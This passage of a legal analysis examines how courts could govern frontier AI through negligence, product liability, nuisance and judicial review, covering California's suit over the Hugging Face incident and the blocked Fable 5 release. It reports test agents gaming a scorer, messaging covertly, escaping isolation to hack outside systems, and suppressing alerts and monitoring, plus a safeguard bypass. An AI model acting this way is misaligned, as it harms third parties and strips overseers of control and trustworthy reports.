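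If courts did treat a release as speech, an AI regulator might have to follow the rules the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get approval before showing a film. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go promptly to a judge to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law does not protect the film. Under these rules, an AI regulator could not simply wait for Rowan to show that its model was safe. It would have to prove in court that the model was dangerous, so approval would lose its main advantage over the other standards in cases where the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue would fit these rules better than ordinary licensing, and OpenAI's evaluation would probably avoid most of the problem because it cannot block a release.

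## Courts judging developers: liability, nuisance and injunctions

No American regulator can refuse a developer permission to release a frontier model, but people injured by a model can already sue its developer. The court judges the release after the event, usually by asking whether the developer took reasonable care. It can order the developer to pay damages and sometimes to change its practices.

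### The case for the courts

Courts are open to people who have no say under the other standards. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack can file a claim that the developer has to answer, even though the hospital has no seat on the developer's safety committee and cannot make a regulator open an inquiry.

Claimants can also get evidence that the developer would rather keep private. Once a case survives its first stage, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question engineers and executives under oath. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies in the 1990s made tens of millions of pages of internal records public. A claimant against an AI developer would want the test results that the company left out of its system card and the messages in which executives decided the launch date.

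Judges and jurors don't rely on AI companies for their budgets or their next jobs. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that an industry may find it harder to capture tort law (the law of civil wrongs) than a single agency, because many courts in different states decide the cases. Companies can still lobby legislatures to limit their liability, and have often done so.

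Tort law also applies without a new statute, since everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they thought in 2024 that lawsuits could help fill the gap until regulation arrived, and most of that gap remains.

### Negligence in a release decision

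Suppose criminals use a model from Rowan, the imaginary developer, to lock a hospital's network, and a patient dies while the staff are working from paper. The patient's family sues Rowan for negligence.

The family must show that Rowan owed the patient a duty of care. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customer or not. AI companies have warned about cyberattacks for years, so Rowan would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

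The duty is narrower for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income they lost because a gas leak had driven thousands of people from their homes. By that reasoning, the patient's family has a claim, but a supplier that lost a week of orders from the hospital may not. This is a serious limit on AI developers' liability, because much of the damage from a cyberattack is lost business.

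Next, the family must show that Rowan breached its duty by not doing something a reasonable developer would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a breach of a safety statute or an industry standard as strong evidence of negligence, while following custom helps a defendant but doesn't prove that it took reasonable care. Rowan's pre-launch records would probably matter most. If its engineers had reported that half of the testers who beat the safeguards also escaped the monitoring, and executives launched anyway without replying, the family could show that Rowan knew about the weakness and ignored it.

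The family must also prove causation. They must show that the attack would probably not have happened if Rowan had taken the missing precaution, and that the link between Rowan's omission and the attack is not so remote that it would be unfair to hold Rowan responsible.

Finally, a negligence claim requires actual harm. Birch, the imaginary developer that skipped most of its tests and got through the year without an incident, made a reckless decision but would owe no damages. Negligence law therefore deters careless launches only when developers fear that a launch will cause harm.

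### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from Learned Hand, the judge who decided *The T.J. Hooper*. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Nobody was on board to raise the alarm, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone there. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. An owner who does not take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

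For a release decision, P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss by two percentage points. It would reduce expected harm by 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million. That is twice its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

A court should apply the test to one precaution at a time. Suppose a second safeguard also costs $20 million but cuts the chance by only another half a point, which saves $10 million. The developer can reasonably buy the first safeguard and leave out the second, even though the two together would pass the test, costing $40 million and saving $50 million.

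The burden includes the effects of delay as well as the price of the safeguard. If extra testing delays a launch by a month, the developer loses a month of revenue, and software companies lose a month in which they could have used the model to find flaws in their code. The loss includes harm to strangers as well as customers, so under the formula a developer must count risks that it might otherwise leave other people to bear.

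The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates. If the claimant's expert thinks the $20 million safeguard cuts the risk by two percentage points and the developer's expert thinks it cuts it by half a point, the expected saving is either $40 million or $10 million, and whether the safeguard was worth its cost depends on which expert the jury believes. Judges rarely ask juries to do this calculation. They tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula mostly helps to explain which facts matter.

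The Hand formula can also give a different result from a safety case. A reviewer estimated that Rowan's model had a 0.25% yearly chance of enabling a $1 billion attack, two and a half times Rowan's own threshold. Selling only to vetted customers would cut the chance to 0.05%, reducing expected harm by 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million a year. If vetting cost Rowan $10 million a year in lost sales, the public launch would fail the safety case but pass the Hand formula. People who think a risk of catastrophe needs a firm ceiling will see this as a defect in negligence law, while those who think thresholds are arbitrary may see it as a defect in the safety case.

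### Other claims against a developer

Negligence is one of several claims a developer can face. The others require different proof, and some are available only to governments or are much easier for them to bring.

| Claim | Who can usually sue | What they must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone injured | A duty of care, a breach, causation and actual harm | Damages |
| Product liability | Anyone whom a product injures | That the model is a product, that it has a defect, and that the defect caused the injury | Damages |
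| Public nuisance | The state, or a private party with a special injury of its own | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public that the defendant helped to create | An order to stop or repair it |
| Consumer protection | The state, or a private party who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | An injunction, repayment and, for the state, penalties |

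**Product liability** is attractive to injured people because they can sometimes win without proving carelessness. California's Supreme Court went furthest in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), holding that once the claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a court applied that rule to frontier models, the developer would carry the burden of proof, as it does in a safety case.

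Product liability law may not cover software, because software may not count as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that most courts said it did not, unless it was built into a physical device. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. Claimants have since tried the same approach against OpenAI. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines claims for defective design and failure to warn with negligence and wrongful death. A new EU directive settles the question in Europe by treating software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, so a company that lost its systems in an attack could not use it.

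Courts could also treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, and make developers pay for harm even if they took every precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, though courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category and rarely apply the rule once a dangerous object has left the defendant's control. That limit could perversely protect a developer that published its weights more than one that kept its model on its own servers.

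**Public nuisance.** The traditional nuisance is a factory that fills a neighbourhood with fumes. States have tried to extend the idea to products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products.

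A state that sues over a model must also show that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. This is hard to show for a widely useful model and easier for a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents on a network that isn't fully isolated.

**Consumer protection.** California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a customer believed it and lost money. That makes fraud under this law the easiest of these claims to prove against a company that publishes a great deal about its own safety.

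### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in environments that were supposed to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

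Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand full records of what agents had done and thought. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They praised OpenAI for its openness, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything that was not already public. A court deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need to know how effective its safeguards were, but Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists this among the matters outside the agreement.

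The investigators also wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. Still, anyone who investigates by invitation has to consider how their report will affect future invitations, which a court does not have to do.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

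His case rests on what OpenAI knew beforehand. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

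Some evidence from before the attack supports him. Greenblatt recounts OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A trial could determine whether a reasonable company would have found the boards and acted before July.

Bonta makes two claims:

1. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that these included Australian government websites, where the agents accessed non-public data in June.
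2. Under public nuisance law, he alleges that unsafe development, training and testing endanger everyone who relies on connected computers, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing in that way.

The nuisance claim needs more than one victim, which is why Bonta stresses the other incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Nuisance law fits this case better than it fitted the opioid or paint cases, because the damage was done by OpenAI's own agents running on its own systems, much like pollution from a factory.

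### What the state wants from OpenAI

California is seeking civil penalties, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair practices, and the surrender of profits. The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe at most $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users who read it, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts have accepted very large counts. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

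The injunction could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would have to define "secure", and a vague order might not survive an appeal. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. A very detailed order, though, could soon be out of date. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A practical solution would be to order specific minimum protections and appoint an expert monitor who could propose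 changes.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Pointing to other labs with the same problem is a weak defence on its own, because a whole industry can be careless. The stronger safeguards help OpenAI more, since a judge may see less need for an injunction if the company has already fixed the fault. California's rules of evidence also bar claimants from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence, so that companies do not put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

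The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's accusation that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the power to compel documents works more slowly than its supporters suggest, though a judge can now enforce it. IBTimes UK reported on 17 November that no court had ruled on either claim.

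### A lawsuit about testing

Bonta's lawsuit is about how OpenAI trains and experiments with its models, not about a public launch. He accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but complains that it removes them or leaves them out during this earlier work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and one of the models behind them was an internal model that the public could not use. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring while in use inside the company, which is internal deployment by any definition.

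California could therefore win without a judge deciding that OpenAI had released any model too early. The result would still affect releases, because every model is trained and tested before release. A developer that had to prove its test environment was secure might start testing later and so launch later. A ruling could also create a legal standard for this stage of development, which most of the proposals for regulatory approval leave out.

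Florida's lawsuit comes closer to challenging a release. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous content to minors, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. At least eight states had filed suits over ChatGPT by November. These suits concern harm to individual users more than catastrophe, but a ruling that a chatbot is a product would apply to both kinds of harm.

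### The Federal Trade Commission and existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating too. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency began its inquiry in the summer and confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

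The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency, unlike a claimant in negligence, can act before anyone has suffered harm. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of going straight to court to recover consumers' money. Its usual remedy is an order governing the company's conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

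Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose to lead the federal Super Intelligence Force, argues that existing law is enough to deal with harm from AI. He points to consumer protection and product liability laws, and to the Justice Department and other agencies, according to Asianet Newsable. The cases against OpenAI support him in one respect, since California and Florida needed no special AI statute to sue.

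But the law he relies on has gaps. Courts have not settled whether a model is a product, and consumer law fits poorly when the victim is a third party such as Hugging Face, which had bought nothing from OpenAI's testing team. Clayton cites aviation and his own time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as examples of promoting an industry and its safety together, but these examples weaken his case because neither industry relies on lawsuits alone. A regulator must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and companies must normally register shares with the SEC before selling them to the public.

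### Proving what caused the harm

A claim may fail on causation even if it would succeed on every other point. Someone whose password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if the victim sues the right developer, the precaution it failed to take might not have prevented the harm.

Suppose the $20 million safeguard would have cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 5% to 3%. Leaving it out was negligent under the Hand formula, because it would have saved $40 million in expected losses. But it would have prevented only two in five such losses, and a claimant must normally show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss that occurred. If the overall odds are the only evidence, every claimant loses despite the negligence. If the safeguard had instead cut the chance from 3% to 1%, the expected saving would be the same, but it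 would have prevented two in three losses and the claimant would win.

Records can often provide better evidence of causation than the odds alone. If the developer's logs show that the attacker used a trick that the missing safeguard always blocks, the claimant can prove causation in that case. Developers hold these logs for models on their own servers, and a court can order them to produce them, but the developer will have none for a copy that someone downloaded.

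Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules on proving causation when victims could not identify who had harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer or other illnesses because their mothers had taken a drug sold by many manufacturers, and most could not say which one had made the doses their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI, because the manufacturers in *Sindell* all made the same drug, whereas models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

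### When somebody else misuses the model

A developer can argue that the criminal who misused its model caused the harm. Under the modern approach, misuse by a third party usually protects the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving likely.

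AI companies publish long lists of the ways criminals might use their models, so foreseeability should often be easy to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn, however, that courts have some freedom in what they call foreseeable. Courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for shootings partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable, though states have differed on the question. Canadian courts may have to decide a similar question. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

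The argument is much weaker when a model acts on its own. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no outside criminal to blame. As agents become more independent, developers may therefore face more liability for what their models do unprompted than for what users make them do.

### Hindsight

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski used a version of the Hand formula to test how far hindsight affects findings of negligence. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a bridge operator through the winter to guard against a flood. Of those who were not told of a flood, 24% thought it should. Of those given the same evidence and told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not paying. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

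Besides warning the jury, a judge can hear evidence on the release decision before evidence on the damage, and focus on documents the developer wrote before the launch. But relying on those documents gives developers a reason to write less down. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers require developers to investigate and record risks, or count doing so as evidence of care. Without such a rule, a careful developer with extensive records may look worse in court than a careless one with none.

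### Delay, conflicting rulings and settlements

Santa Clara County sued the lead paint companies in 2000, and the case ended in 2019. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, so a final judgment on a 2026 release could come after people have stopped using the technology. A state can seek a preliminary injunction much sooner, and California's courts tend to favour the state if it is reasonably likely to win a case under a statute that provides for injunctions. Even before a ruling, a developer facing years of litigation and awkward testimony may improve its practices to avoid another lawsuit.

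Each state also has its own tort law, and juries differ. California could order OpenAI to isolate its tests one way while another state demanded something else. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers about the July attack, any of which might bring its own case. Developers that want to operate nationally would probably follow the strictest order, which is expensive but workable. Conflicting results also have some value while nobody knows the right standard, because one judge's mistake does not bind the whole country. Courts can reduce needless conflict by grouping similar cases, as California has begun to do with private lawsuits over ChatGPT.

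Settlements are a harder problem to fix. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Families may need the money, and a developer may pay well to keep its documents out of a public trial. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases in January 2026. Other judges can still follow the preliminary ruling that the app could count as a product, but no jury decided whether its design was defective. A state is freer than a family to refuse a private deal, and it can insist that a judge approve and publish the terms. If California settles with OpenAI, other developers could learn from those terms what they need to change, but the settlement would not establish whether OpenAI had broken the law.

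## Courts judging governments: the blocked release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government that orders a developer to withdraw a model has made its own deployment decision, and people affected by the order can ask a court to cancel it. In this process, called judicial review, the judge considers whether officials had the legal power to act and gave adequate reasons, not whether to award damages for harm the model caused.

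In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. A customer sued, but the department lifted its restrictions before any judge ruled on them. The episode still shows which parts of such a decision a court could examine and which it would probably have to leave alone.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

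Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

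On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At about 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered most foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

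On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

The White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Amodei refused, so officials reluctantly imposed the controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that senior officials called the controls a last resort. An official told Axios that the government had not restricted other companies'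 models because none was as capable as Mythos.

Officials already had doubts about Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the bypass, but the evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

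According to Anthropic, it had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody would describe. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic listed could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

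Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but they are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. They don't completely resolve the government's concern, because a bypass that exposes a harmless ability suggests that somebody might find a more harmful bypass, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous than its rivals.

The end of the dispute is harder for the government to explain. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls even though the filter fixed only one bypass and others might still exist. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, it is hard to see why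 the old safeguards justified an emergency order. Lutnick may have put more weight on Anthropic's promises to work with the government on future releases.

### The powers Lutnick claimed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that a foreign military could use. The department normally publishes a rule that names the technology and the destinations. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but that the letter to Anthropic was unprecedentedly broad.

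Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act lists informing a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control, which helps the government's case. But the Act also describes a process for identifying these technologies that involves other departments and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

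Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted such letters with ordinary licence applications, which other departments do review. His testimony doesn't settle whether someone first had to identify the models as an emerging technology.

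Lutnick's other power comes from a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Fable 5's hacking ability gave officials some basis for that worry, but it is much less clear how the regulation could justify requiring a licence for a programmer in Canada.

### Whether using a model online is an export

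Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports and similar transfers. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but the model itself doesn't move. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the model.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department could therefore make a reasonable case for restricting which of Anthropic's foreign employees handle the weights. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so this argument wouldn't justify cutting off public access to the models.

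Some answers might also count as technology, because the regulations cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, which could include working instructions for a cyberattack. Most requests to Fable 5 are not for such information, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

The government's broadest argument, that access is itself an export, has considerable difficulties. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

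A government lawyer could respond that customers can partly copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to the rules on software. Under those rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make the program's release an export, it probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

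Rozenshtein thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". They may disagree less than this suggests, because Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The department has a respectable argument for controlling the weights and perhaps some dangerous answers, but a weak one for the order it issued.

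### *Legion Legaltech v. United States*

Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than challenge the export controls in court, Mondaq (2026) reports. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The Californian company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and had a development team in Canada that depended on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block while the case continued, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

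Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked a provision protecting the flow of "informational materials" across borders, which is in a different statute, the one behind most economic sanctions. It called its losses existential, saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors while the model was unavailable.

The government lifted the controls a week later. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No court decided whether the order was lawful or whether using a model online counts as an export.

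Legion might have been able to keep the case alive. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Lutnick's letter of 30 June expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The firm has a side in the dispute, but the sentence it quotes from the letter would have been useful evidence that the order could return. By then, though, Legion had its model back and much less reason to pay for years of litigation.

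### How courts review an agency's technical decisions

Three Supreme Court cases set out the usual approach.

**Legal authority.** In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge who applied that ruling to Fable 5 would not have to accept the department's view that access is an export, and would probably be more sceptical of it because BIS had published the opposite view for years.

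**Adequate reasons.** An agency has to look at the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts led to its choice. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration scrapped it because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags instead. An agency also has to defend its decision using the reasons it gave at the time, so Kessler's testimony in July could not make up for a poorly explained letter from June.

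**Scientific predictions.** In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation, although nobody could be certain of this. The Court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. An estimate of how likely criminals are to find a serious bypass in Fable 5 is a prediction of that kind.

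The cases are more consistent than they might seem, because even a judge who defers to a prediction needs to see that someone made it and why. In *Baltimore Gas*, the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and explained why it thought its assumption was acceptable. If Commerce had written that its testers expected skilled attackers to turn the Amazon bypass into something much worse within a month, a judge would have been very reluctant to disagree. A bare reference to national security gives the judge much less to defer to.

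### The export control exemption

The biggest obstacle to a lawsuit like Legion's is that courts mostly apply these standards to agencies through the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted export controls from the relevant parts of it. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the department doesn't have to consult the public before it makes a rule, and courts cannot use the usual test for striking down poorly reasoned decisions. *Loper Bright* also interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, so lawyers could argue about how far it applies to export controls.

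Courts can still consider claims that officials violated the Constitution or acted completely outside their powers, but the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's listing on an export blacklist. It held that the company had to show that officials had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and that a debatable reading of the law was not enough. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of such claims in a nuclear licensing case in 2025.

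This would have made Legion's case much harder. The order's most obvious fault was its lack of explanation, which the exemption largely protects from review. Legion's argument that access is not an export was stronger, but the judge might have required Legion to show that the department was plainly wrong, not just probably wrong.

### Anthropic's other case

Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute, and the results show what a court can do when it applies the usual standards. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

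On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its views, given it no proper notice and acted arbitrarily, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government offered to justify itself "slim". Comparing the government's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software with the government's continuing interest in using Mythos did not require her to know how Claude works.

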